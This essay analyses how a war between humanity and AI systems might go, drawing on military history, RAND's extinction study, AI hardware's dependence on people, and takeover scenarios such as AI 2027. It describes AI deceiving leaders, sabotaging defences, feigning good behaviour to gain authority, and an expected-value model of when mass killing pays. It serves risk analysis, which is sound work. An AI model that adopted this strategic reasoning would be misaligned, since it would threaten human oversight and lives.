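Dupuy distrusted forecasts based on Lanchester's equations because they leave out fear and confusion. He thought that armies spread out mainly because soldiers were afraid, and that real combat always goes more slowly than exercises because nobody in an exercise fears for their life. Machines might not have this limit. The Dupuy Institute suggests that cheap, expendable robots that feel no fear could make massed forces effective again. Paul Scharre has made a similar argument about swarms of drones. However, the same kind of computers that guide a swarm can also guide the guns that shoot it down, and massed robots would be an easy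 target for them.

Soldiers also get tired. Dupuy's team assumed that a fighter in an important battle is directly engaged for only about an hour a day. A machine might fight for all 24 hours, although soldiers spend much of their idle time waiting for the enemy or for supplies, and machines would have to wait for those too.

Whether most soldiers are reluctant to kill is much more disputed. S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian who later contributed to Dupuy's study, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of the infantrymen in a typical Second World War action fired their weapons, and often only 15 per cent. He said he based this on interviews with about 400 companies soon after they had fought. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, used the claim in *On Killing* (1995) to argue that most people strongly resist killing, and that armies later learned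 to overcome this through more realistic training.

The historian Roger Spiller cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures in 1988. He found no sign in Marshall's papers that he had counted how many men fired, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews could not remember him asking. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the same war. The officers seldom complained that their men would not shoot, and some complained that they shot too much. Marshall may have been right that some soldiers held their fire, but his percentages are unreliable.

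Even if only a fifth of soldiers fire their weapons, replacing them with machines that always fire would have a limited effect on battles. The machines would be five times as effective, which by Lanchester's square law makes up for being outnumbered by a little more than two to one.

Refusal could matter more when the victims are unarmed. Massacres by humans require many people to take part, and some of them might refuse or warn the victims, though history gives little reason to rely on this. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse any older men who felt unable to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. About a dozen stepped forward at first, and more dropped out once the shooting had started, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day.

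An AI side with enough robots would not need anyone's cooperation. That need is a weak protection, but losing it would matter at every stage of a war, whereas an advantage in firepower matters only when there is someone to fight.

### Defeating an army, disabling a state and killing everyone

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with a ground attack that lasted 100 hours, but Saddam Hussein's government survived. In 2003 an American-led invasion destroyed that government within weeks, but the victors then faced years of armed resistance. Neither war came close to killing most Iraqis. Superior weapons were decisive against the army but became less useful as the aims became more ambitious.

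Killing large numbers of people has never required advanced weapons. *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021*, a post on ACOUP by the military historian Bret Devereaux, describes very high rates of death in war among hunter-gatherers. Most victims died in ambushes and raids rather than in battles, and had little chance to fight back. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. They could do so because they controlled the roads and the local government, and no outside force stopped them.

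More accurate weapons can reduce destruction. The distance at which a nuclear explosion destroys a target grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs a warhead only an eighth as powerful. The total explosive power of the American arsenal fell by almost nine-tenths between 1960 and the mid-1990s, partly because its weapons became more accurate. Accurate weapons might let an AI side that wanted only to disable governments kill fewer people than a human army would, but they could also help an AI side hunt people down.

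An AI side might be able to win permanently by disabling every state, without killing everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) would classify a war that killed a tenth of humanity as "catastrophic" if people could eventually recover, but as "existential" if it left an AI side permanently in charge. Evidence that people are hard to exterminate is therefore only partly reassuring.

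### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published the most detailed public study of whether AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They did not examine whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

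RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. It considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving leaders with false messages or sensor data, and AI taking control of the weapons itself. The report concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are not enough warheads to target everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

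The team took engineered pandemics more seriously, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. They noted that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They thought something even deadlier was probably possible. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, because AI would have to reach and kill them too. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

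The climate scenario came closest to disproving the researchers' hypothesis. They thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, but they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Producing the gases would require running a huge chemical industry without anyone noticing its purpose.

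They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways. It would have to aim for extinction, since none of the scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid being stopped. It would also have to keep working without people to maintain it, because it would still have to deal with survivors after society collapsed.

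Any such plan would fail today because it could not meet the last requirement. The researchers expected AI's infrastructure to shut down once enough people had died, so an AI side would first need robots that could run power stations and make replacement parts. By the time it had those robots, it might be strong enough to win without killing everyone.

The study is good evidence that no single existing weapon makes extinction easy, but it is weaker evidence about a war. The team looked mainly at one method at a time, though they accepted that an attacker might combine several, in which case no single method would need to kill nearly everyone. They also treated a few thousand survivors as enough for recovery, which is reasonable after a natural disaster, but the survivors of a war might still have an enemy.

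In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that RAND left out the possibility that humans would lose control first. An AI in control of the world would not need to hurry or hide. It could order some people to kill others, or take as long as it liked to hunt down the rest. The group points out that past genocides did not need advanced technology once the killers were in control.

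The objection is correct about what would happen after a takeover, and it makes secrecy much less important. But it assumes that the AI has already taken over, which is the hardest step. RAND's work is most useful for the period before a takeover, when humans could still fight back. It suggests that an AI side could not skip the struggle for control by launching one overwhelming attack.

### What drones and cyberattacks show so far

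Drones are the clearest recent example of a new weapon quickly changing a war. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, estimated in early 2025 that they caused about 70 per cent of the casualties on both sides of the war with Russia. Dupuy's team found that armies usually took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon after its invention. Small drones had existed for years before the invasion, but they went from a minor role to the main cause of casualties in about three years of fighting.

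Kostenko's figure is one official's estimate of drones' share of casualties, not the total number. A weapon's share can rise because another weapon is scarce, and Ukraine was badly short of artillery shells for part of the war. Both armies also reacted as Dupuy would have expected, with soldiers near the front moving in very small groups and staying under cover. Neither side could advance quickly. People flew most of the drones, so the figure is weak evidence about machines that choose their own targets.

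*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of dangerous AI, says that Russian drones disabled a third of Ukraine's electricity grid in a week, even though only a fifth of them got through. These attacks far behind the front, in October 2022, also used missiles. Losing much of its electricity did not stop Ukraine from fighting, and its army recaptured the city of Kherson the next month.

The essay argues that AI will help most with weapons that depend more on knowledge than on materials. Nuclear weapons require large factories even with AI's advice, but a cyberattack requires little besides skill and computers. The essay leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more when both have AI, but says attackers will probably have the advantage against old systems that nobody has updated. Many power stations and water systems depend on these.

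The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A good result shows that a model has some of the necessary skills, but not how well it would do against a real organisation whose staff were watching for attacks.

Breaking into computers also kills few people directly. In RAND's terms, hacking would help an AI gain control of physical systems but would not let it operate without people.

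Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, but it also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. That judgment does not cover later systems, which a war with advanced AI would by definition involve.

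### Weapons that do not exist yet

All of this evidence concerns weapons that people already have or can describe. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that humanity has so far had to worry about only nuclear and biological weapons as threats to its survival because it has not discovered others, not because it chose not to develop them. An AI far better at science than people are might discover several. In that case, we could learn little about a future war from RAND's finding that the world's warheads could not kill everyone.

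The history of the atomic bomb supports this reply. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's main conclusion was that new weapons do not change the balance of power until armies develop new tactics for them, and the bomb was the one exception it made. The Americans needed no new tactics when they used the bomb in 1945, three weeks after its first test, and the Japanese could not have saved their cities by spreading out their troops.

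The most important feature of a new weapon, then, may be whether people can protect themselves from it by scattering and taking cover. They can do this against bullets, shells and drones, and to some extent against nuclear bombs. Isolation protects some people from a disease, but nobody could take cover from an atmosphere too hot to live in. An AI side that wanted to kill everyone would gain most from weapons that leave nowhere to shelter. Human attackers would seldom want such weapons, because they would be bound to die too.

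Still, building the atomic bomb took industry as well as knowledge. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built towns for them. A new weapon designed by AI might also need factories, materials and tests, and people watching for those might find them in time. But the American government hid its factories from the Japanese throughout the war.

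## Friendly fire, blowback and retaliation

Human attackers have usually had some reason to fear their own most destructive weapons. Gas can drift back with the wind, an epidemic can spread to both armies, and an enemy who survives may retaliate with the same weapon. Some people expect a war with AI to be worse than other wars because an AI side would have "no friendly fire".

The phrase can mean that AI systems would not hit each other by mistake, that an AI side would be safe from blowback when it used weapons that harm only living things, or that humans could not retaliate in kind. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an AI side might make many mistakes in battle and still be immune to disease.

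### How often armies hit their own side

In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or 24 per cent, and hit 72 of the 467 wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* (1991). It also killed nine British soldiers. The Pentagon had first attributed only 11 American deaths to friendly fire. It raised the number after testing for the chemical traces that American munitions leave behind, the article reports.

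*Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that friendly fire accounted for at least 12 per cent of casualties where good medical records existed from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. It suggested that 15 to 20 per cent might be normal, and that the usual estimate by military writers, about 2 per cent, was much too low. The American colonel Steinweg also reviewed old medical studies in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* and urged the armed forces to admit the size of the problem.

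Friendly fire can account for a high share of a side's deaths even when mistakes are few. In 1991 the Americans dominated the battlefield so completely that almost all the fire was theirs. If the Iraqis had killed ten times as many Americans, the 35 deaths from friendly fire would have been 3 per cent of the total. An AI side with overwhelming strength could likewise cause a large share of its own losses while losing very little.

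Soldiers often hit their own side even when nobody has mistaken a friend for an enemy. The US Army examined 58 incidents from earlier wars in which troops fired directly at friendly forces. Poor coordination caused 45 per cent of them, mistaken identity 26 per cent and inexperience 19 per cent. AI systems that shared one map of the battlefield could avoid many failures of coordination, and copies of an experienced system would start with its experience. Mistaken identity would be harder to eliminate, because it depends on what sensors can detect and whether friendly units can identify themselves.

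The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would be unwise to try to prevent all friendly fire, because soldiers who had to be certain before shooting would lose more people to the enemy. An AI side might accept more accidents in exchange for speed if it could replace its machines easily. The machines also might not lose confidence in their leaders and become reluctant to attack, as human troops do when their own side fires on them.

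### When automated weapons choose the wrong target

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles, fired on allied aircraft in two incidents and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

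One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were too broad because they were based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado should have replied automatically to a coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft, but its equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about. A second code might have saved the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery, whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

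The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The automated system made the first mistake, and its supervisors had too little time and information to correct it.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when friends greatly outnumber enemies. Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the first 30 days of the war, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. A system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would still have raised about four false alarms. The real task was harder, because the approximately 60 Patriot units could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, by the Defense Science Board's estimate.

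The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* includes a 1991 case involving the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighters during an Iranian attack, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. The case is evidence that modern forces still misidentify friendly aircraft, but not that automation was to blame, because the military had not finished investigating the cause.

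Advanced AI would probably recognise targets much better than software from 2003, but its enemies would try to confuse it by jamming its signals or imitating its identification codes. Copies of one system would also share its blind spots. A faulty rule could affect every weapon that used it until someone noticed, unlike a tired gunner's mistake, which affects one gun. If some copies had stayed loyal to humans, the AI side would also have to tell them apart from its own, even though they looked and behaved alike.

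An AI side would therefore probably still make mistakes. It would probably make fewer than a human army, and they would matter less to it.

### Gas that drifted back

On 25 September 1915, near the French town of Loos, the British army used poison gas for the first time. It released about 140 tons of chlorine from some 5,100 cylinders, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the gas troops, wrote in his diary that the wind was almost calm and very unfavourable, but that the battle could not wait. Britain had agreed to attack alongside the French.

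The gas helped two divisions on the right to advance. Elsewhere it moved too slowly or, according to the National Army Museum, blew back into the British trenches. Some cylinders also leaked. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 2,632 British gas casualties, including seven deaths. The historian Albert Palazzo gives 2,639 for the first three days, also including seven deaths. Neither total separates brief symptoms from lasting injuries. British casualties from all causes reached about 59,000 in three weeks, so the army's own gas caused less than 5 per cent of them.

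Britain kept using gas despite this. Its engineers fixed the leaking connections, and British troops went on to launch 150 of the war's roughly 220 gas-cloud attacks. All the main armies increasingly fired gas in shells, which depended less on the wind. The armies accepted blowback and then reduced it, so it seems to have restrained them very little.

### Disease among the attackers

In April 1942 American bombers raided Tokyo and other Japanese cities, and most of them flew on to China. Japan's army then invaded the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi to destroy airfields and punish people who had helped the crews. That summer the army's biological warfare units spread cholera, typhoid, plague and other diseases there, and Japanese soldiers entered some of the contaminated areas.

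By the usual figures, more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers then fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly from cholera. The historian Sheldon Harris's *Factories of Death* (1994) made these figures well known, but they come from one Japanese prisoner whom the Americans questioned later in the war. He said he had seen them at a headquarters in Nanjing, and he thought the true numbers were higher because officers liked to reduce unpleasant figures. However, cholera and dysentery were common among armies in China, so some of these men would probably have fallen ill anyway.

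It is even less clear how many Chinese people the diseases killed. Claire Chennault, an American air commander in China, wrote that the whole campaign killed a quarter of a million Chinese soldiers and civilians, but he did not separate deaths from disease from those in massacres and battle.

If the prisoner's figures are roughly right, Japan suffered far more from its own weapon than Britain did at Loos, yet its biological warfare programme continued until 1945. Other governments have taken the danger more seriously. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he said their effects could be uncontrollable and might include global epidemics. Giving them up was also easier because the United States had nuclear weapons.

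An AI side could not catch cholera, and gas would be almost harmless to it. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* explains that chlorine injures people by forming hydrochloric acid in their airways. Chlorine can also corrode metal, but an AI side could protect its computers by keeping the air out. Any restraint in using gas or disease would therefore have to come from the harm to people the AI side needed.

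### Nuclear winter

A nuclear attack might harm the attacker even if nobody fired back. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in 1983 that a large first strike could therefore be suicidal. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than 5 billion deaths from famine.

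Their most disputed assumption is that the fires would put about 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. A 2018 study from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause lasting cooling. Xia's co-author Alan Robock replied that the study had underestimated the fires. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, so a human attacker would have to treat nuclear winter as a serious possibility.

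A nuclear winter would endanger an AI side mainly by killing its workers and destroying the economy that supported it. The AI itself would not starve, and cold air would make its computers easier to cool. Its solar panels would produce less electricity, but power stations that use fuel could keep running if someone supplied them.

The explosions would do more direct damage. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the strategic problems of trying to kill everyone, points out that nuclear strikes on every city would also destroy most or all of the data centres where the AI ran. Explosions high in the atmosphere also produce electrical pulses that can damage equipment over a wide area. These pulses are one of the few hazards that threaten machines without directly harming people. In 1962 an American nuclear test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

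### Why gas stayed off European battlefields

In the Second World War, both sides in Europe held large stocks of poison gas but hardly used it in battle. Historians disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for a war with AI.

The best-known explanation for why Germany held back from gas warfare in the Second World War is fear of retaliation. In 1942 Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would drop it on targets across Germany. German cities became more exposed as the Allies gained control of the air. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but in 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too.

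Other wars of the period fit this explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937, against enemies that could not retaliate with gas. But the possibility of retaliation does not always deter an attack. Before Germany's first chlorine attack in 1915, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria worried that the Allies would copy it and that the prevailing wind would favour them. Germany attacked anyway, and the British used gas at Loos five months later.

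Some historians put more weight on doubts about gas's usefulness. Frederic Brown argued in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that armies had never fully included gas in their plans and training, so they were not ready to use it when it might have helped. Gas also slows an advance, because troops must wear masks and avoid contaminated ground. Germany wanted to move quickly in its early campaigns, and its army relied on many horses, which were hard to protect. Jeffrey Legro attributed Germany's restraint to its army's preference for fast attacks in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995).

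Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) emphasises the stigma against using gas. The stigma was real but limited. Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it largely on practical grounds, including the risk of retaliation. The Nazis murdered millions of people with gas in camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

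These causes probably reinforced each other, since an army that dislikes a weapon is easier to deter from using it. Fear of retaliation seems the most important, because it also explains why gas was used in Ethiopia and China. But none of them would reliably restrain an AI side. Humans could not threaten it with gas, contaminated ground would not stop its machines, and it might not share the human stigma.

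### Whether humans could retaliate in another way

Goldstein doubts that nuclear weapons would threaten AI systems more than other weapons would. He suggests that systems with physical or even partly biological bodies might agree on limits with humans more easily, since both would have something to lose. This would work only if an AI system cared about its body, and one that kept copies elsewhere might treat its body as replaceable equipment.

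Retaliation doesn't have to use the same weapon as the attack. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein, in a letter that the Iraqi foreign minister refused to accept, that the United States would retaliate severely if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Many people took this as a hint at nuclear weapons. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in the war, but it did set fire to hundreds of oil wells, so the warning failed to deter at least one of the acts it covered.

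Humans could threaten an AI side's data centres, power lines and chip factories, or delete its weights. *Extinction Attacks* describes a scenario in which a pandemic meant to kill everyone kills 100 million people. If the survivors knew that an AI was responsible, they would probably shut it down and try to remove its weights from every server. An AI side therefore has a strong reason to fear a failed attack, if people can identify it as the attacker and find its copies.

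Cutting off electricity would also harm humans. Modern cities need it for water, food storage and hospitals, so a long blackout could kill many people. But people lived without electricity until the late nineteenth century, while computers cannot run without it. The third claim is correct if "in kind" means with the same weapon, but humans might still be able to retaliate in other ways.

### What AI hardware needs from people

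The RAND researchers pointed out that an AI side that was safe from a disease could still fail if the disease killed the people who maintained its infrastructure. *Extinction Attacks* estimates that an AI would have to take over work on power generation and the grid within hours or days, and that its computers would wear out within a few years unless it could replace them. These are the essay's own rough estimates, but what is known about electricity and chips supports most of them.

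Electricity would fail first. Data centres usually have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for one to a few days. After that they would need the grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. An AI might be able to do much of the work in a control room. In 2020, New York's grid operator kept its control rooms running through the first wave of COVID-19 with a few dozen staff who lived on site, but they depended on many other people to repair lines, run power stations and deliver fuel.

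Some sources of power would last longer than others. Gas-fired power stations usually need a constant supply of gas by pipeline. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without new fuel, but its safety systems would probably shut it down if the grid failed. Dams and solar farms could keep working for longer with little attention. A small part of the AI side might therefore survive beside a dam for years, but it could do little without robots.

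Maintenance would be the next problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About half of them, roughly 200, came from faults in the processors or their memory. If each of these faults had permanently disabled a processor, about 8 per cent of the processors would fail each year. At that rate, half would still be working after about eight years.

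That is longer than *Extinction Attacks* allows, and an AI side could extend it further by running its processors less hard and keeping some switched off as spares. But Meta's processors were fairly new, and technicians maintained them. In an abandoned building, a broken cooling pump could stop thousands of working processors at once.

An AI side would also need spare parts for the buildings and the grid. Pumps, fans and power supplies are fairly simple to make, and the AI side could take many of them from other sites. Large transformers, which change the voltage on power lines, are harder to replace. In recent years buyers have often had to wait two years or more for one, even with all the factories working.

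Making new chips would be the hardest step. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory and goes through hundreds of processes. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns, and thousands of other companies supply it with parts. Chip factories are also easy to disrupt. After a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal.

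An AI side would not have to rebuild all of this at once. If it loses a fraction λ of its working processors each year and makes *P* new ones, its stock settles at *P*/λ, where production equals losses. At a loss rate of 8 per cent a year, it would have to make 800,000 processors a year to maintain 10 million, but only 80,000 to maintain a million. It could also make older types of chip, which are slower but need simpler machines. It would have until its existing hardware wore out to get this industry started.

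### How robots would change the answer

Robots that could do the work of electricians, mechanics and miners would remove most of this dependence. They would not all have to be developed at the same time, because robots able to keep some power stations and data centres running would give an AI side years to work out how to make chips. The robots would also wear out, so they would need to be able to build their own replacements, including the motors and batteries.

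*Extinction Attacks* suggests that the AI side might instead keep some people alive and force them to work. A disease would then be harder to use, because the AI side would have to protect its workers. The workers would also need food, medicine and somewhere to live, and they could sabotage the equipment. If they were spread across many countries, they would be difficult to guard without robots, whose work they would be doing.

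*Extinction Attacks* recommends keeping human workers in the AI supply chain and keeping data centres connected to national grids, so that an AI that attacked humanity could not be confident of surviving. Companies have commercial reasons to do the opposite. Automation saves wages, and some companies build generators beside their data centres because a grid connection can take years. Preserving this protection would therefore cost money, and companies could easily remove it through many ordinary business decisions.

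### Which weapons lose their old restraint

For each weapon, the table shows what has made human attackers cautious and what would make an AI side cautious. The last column assumes that robots can run and replace everything the AI side needs.

| Weapon | Human attackers | AI side that needs human workers | AI side with enough robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Infection of their own people | Loss of its workers | Almost nothing |
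| Poison gas | Drifting gas and retaliation in kind | Loss of workers nearby | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear weapons | Retaliation, fallout and possibly famine | Loss of data centres, power and workers | Loss of data centres, power and robots |
| Attacks on electricity grids | Retaliation against their own grid | Loss of its own power | Loss of power, unless it has separate generators |
| Conventional bombing | Retaliation | Retaliation against its hardware | Retaliation against its hardware |

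The risk of harming its own side would deter an AI least from using disease, which cannot infect it. That risk would also do little to deter it from using gas, but this matters less because gas kills people only where someone releases it. Nuclear weapons and attacks on the grid would remain dangerous to an AI side for as long as it relied on large buildings full of electronics. Whichever weapon it used, the AI side would also have to consider retaliation if the attack failed and humans could still reach its hardware.

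A lack of restraint does not make an attack more likely to succeed. An AI side with nothing to fear from a disease would still have to reach the isolated communities that RAND identified as the main obstacle to extinction. But it could try more than once, whereas people who released such a disease would risk their own lives each time.

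## Whether a capable agent would choose mass destruction

An AI side that had little to fear from its own weapons would still need a reason to use them. Many human conquerors could have killed a defeated people but chose to tax them instead. An AI's choice would depend largely on timing, because killing people might help it win a war, but after a victory it could only free some land and remove whatever small threat they still posed.

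### Reasons to kill

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The AI would want energy and materials for whatever it was trying to do, and living things contain both. The sun has far more energy, but the AI could still take the energy in living things, as long as it got more than it spent collecting it. It could also kill everyone indirectly by surrounding the sun with machines that captured its light, which would freeze the Earth.

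Soares also argues that an AI would have a strategic reason to kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if humans alone were not. The first AI could try to watch everyone closely enough to prevent this, but people would keep looking for ways to evade it, and he thinks killing them would be easier. Some readers object that humans have not killed all the cows. He answers that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and that horses with no economic use are still alive because some people like them.

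While a war lasts, people are a more immediate threat, because they can switch off computers and bomb data centres. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI that had gained most of the power but not all of it might kill most people to keep what it had. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

Neither purpose requires killing everyone. According to *Extinction Attacks*, killing half of all people might be enough. Even if the survivors were slightly stronger than the AI just after the attack, they would lose if the AI could increase its power faster than they could rebuild theirs.

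### Killing after victory and killing to win

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, companies keep racing each other and almost everyone dies. Late in 2027 the leading American AI could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and becomes indispensable. It then reaches a secret compromise with its Chinese rival at the expense of humans.

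By 2029 people know that AI systems could easily overpower them. The AI waits because it cares about succeeding reliably and is growing stronger all the time. In mid-2030, when its factories have filled large parts of the ocean and people are in the way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest. This is hardly a war, because the AI already controls the governments and the media and has no enemy left to defeat.

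In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, an AI called U3 starts killing people before governments and companies have handed over power. It can't wait for them to do so because its rivals become stronger every day, and some have already warned people about it. It tricks the United States and China into fighting each other so that they use up their missiles, and then it starts a pandemic.

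U3 still needs workers, so it protects some recruits in advance, many of them from criminal groups and cults. It offers vaccines to governments that surrender. Russia accepts, and the United States and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. By January 2027 only 3 per cent of humanity is alive. By 2031 robots outnumber U3's human workers and it no longer needs people. It keeps the survivors alive under glass domes because it has a trace of morality left and the domes take few of its resources.

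Clymer calls this his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and he admits that his guesses are probably far off. One reader objected that 3 per cent of the population could not maintain the industries U3 would need. The story is weak evidence that such events will happen, but comparing it with *AI 2027* clarifies the motives. U3 kills billions of people to win and spares the rest afterwards. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills almost everyone after it has already won without a war.

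An AI could also have both motives. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people, more than a few per cent, take their side. The war kills a large part of humanity, and the AI side wins with its human allies' help. The survivors live pleasantly for a few years, until the AI side has built an economy that can run without them. It then uses the survivors, including its former allies, and the rest of the living world as fuel and building material.

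### Ways an attack could go wrong

An AI could not be sure how many people an attack would kill, because it could not rehearse an attack on all of humanity. If the attack killed too few, the survivors could retaliate. More preparation would make this failure less likely, but *Extinction Attacks* points out that it would also give people more time to notice.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that killing everyone with a disease is "far from the slam-dunk" that Kokotajlo's scenario describes. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks people with medicine that advanced could also defend themselves much better against a new disease. If the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

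In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo mainly answers that this depends on having a friendly AI nearly as strong as the hostile ones. In his scenario, people would ask for defences from the same AI systems that are planning the attack, and those systems could quietly neglect the defences that mattered. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that people could catch them by asking human experts to list the best defences and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree that an omission proved bad intentions.

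He conceded that events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than in *AI 2027*, and more like a messy war than a single decisive strike, but he still expects the AI side to win. If a clean strike is unlikely, though, an attack is less attractive to the AI, because a messy war gives people time to find and destroy its hardware.

*Extinction Attacks* suggests that an AI could instead negotiate openly, or hide and pursue its goals on a small scale. It could also behave well for decades while people handed over more authority, provided that each new AI model shared its goals. All these options would let it attack later, so years of good behaviour would not prove that it was peaceful. The essay recommends making deals more attractive to AI than hiding or gradually gaining authority, because these would make a later attack easier. Barnett's hope that law and trade could keep the peace also depends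 on deals remaining attractive.

But waiting has a price for an AI that, like U3, has rivals that might overtake it.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI side is fighting for a prize worth 1 and has a 0.7 chance of winning without mass killing. Mass killing would raise that chance to 0.8 but destroy a fifth of the prize, perhaps because the AI side would lose workers and the factories they run. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

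Goldstein values each strategy by multiplying the chance of victory by the share of the prize that survives. Holding back gives the AI side a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, for a value of 0.70. Mass killing raises the chance of victory to 80% but destroys 20% of the prize, for a value of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. By this measure, the AI side should hold back.

More generally, let *p* be the AI side's chance of victory without mass killing, *q* its chance with mass killing, and *d* the share of the prize that the killing destroys. Mass killing is the better choice if *q*(1 − *d*) is greater than *p*, or equivalently if *d* is less than 1 − *p*/*q*. In the example, this limit is 0.125, so mass killing is the better choice for the AI side if it would destroy less than an eighth of the prize.

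| Change to the example | Value without mass killing | Value with mass killing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.70 | 0.64 | Hold back |
| Mass killing destroys only a tenth of the prize | 0.70 | 0.72 | Kill |
| Mass killing raises the chance of victory to 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Kill |
| The chance of victory without mass killing is only 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | Kill |
| The war destroys a tenth of the prize even without mass killing | 0.63 | 0.64 | Kill |

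Having enough robots to replace human workers could easily reverse the answer, because mass killing would then destroy much less of the prize.

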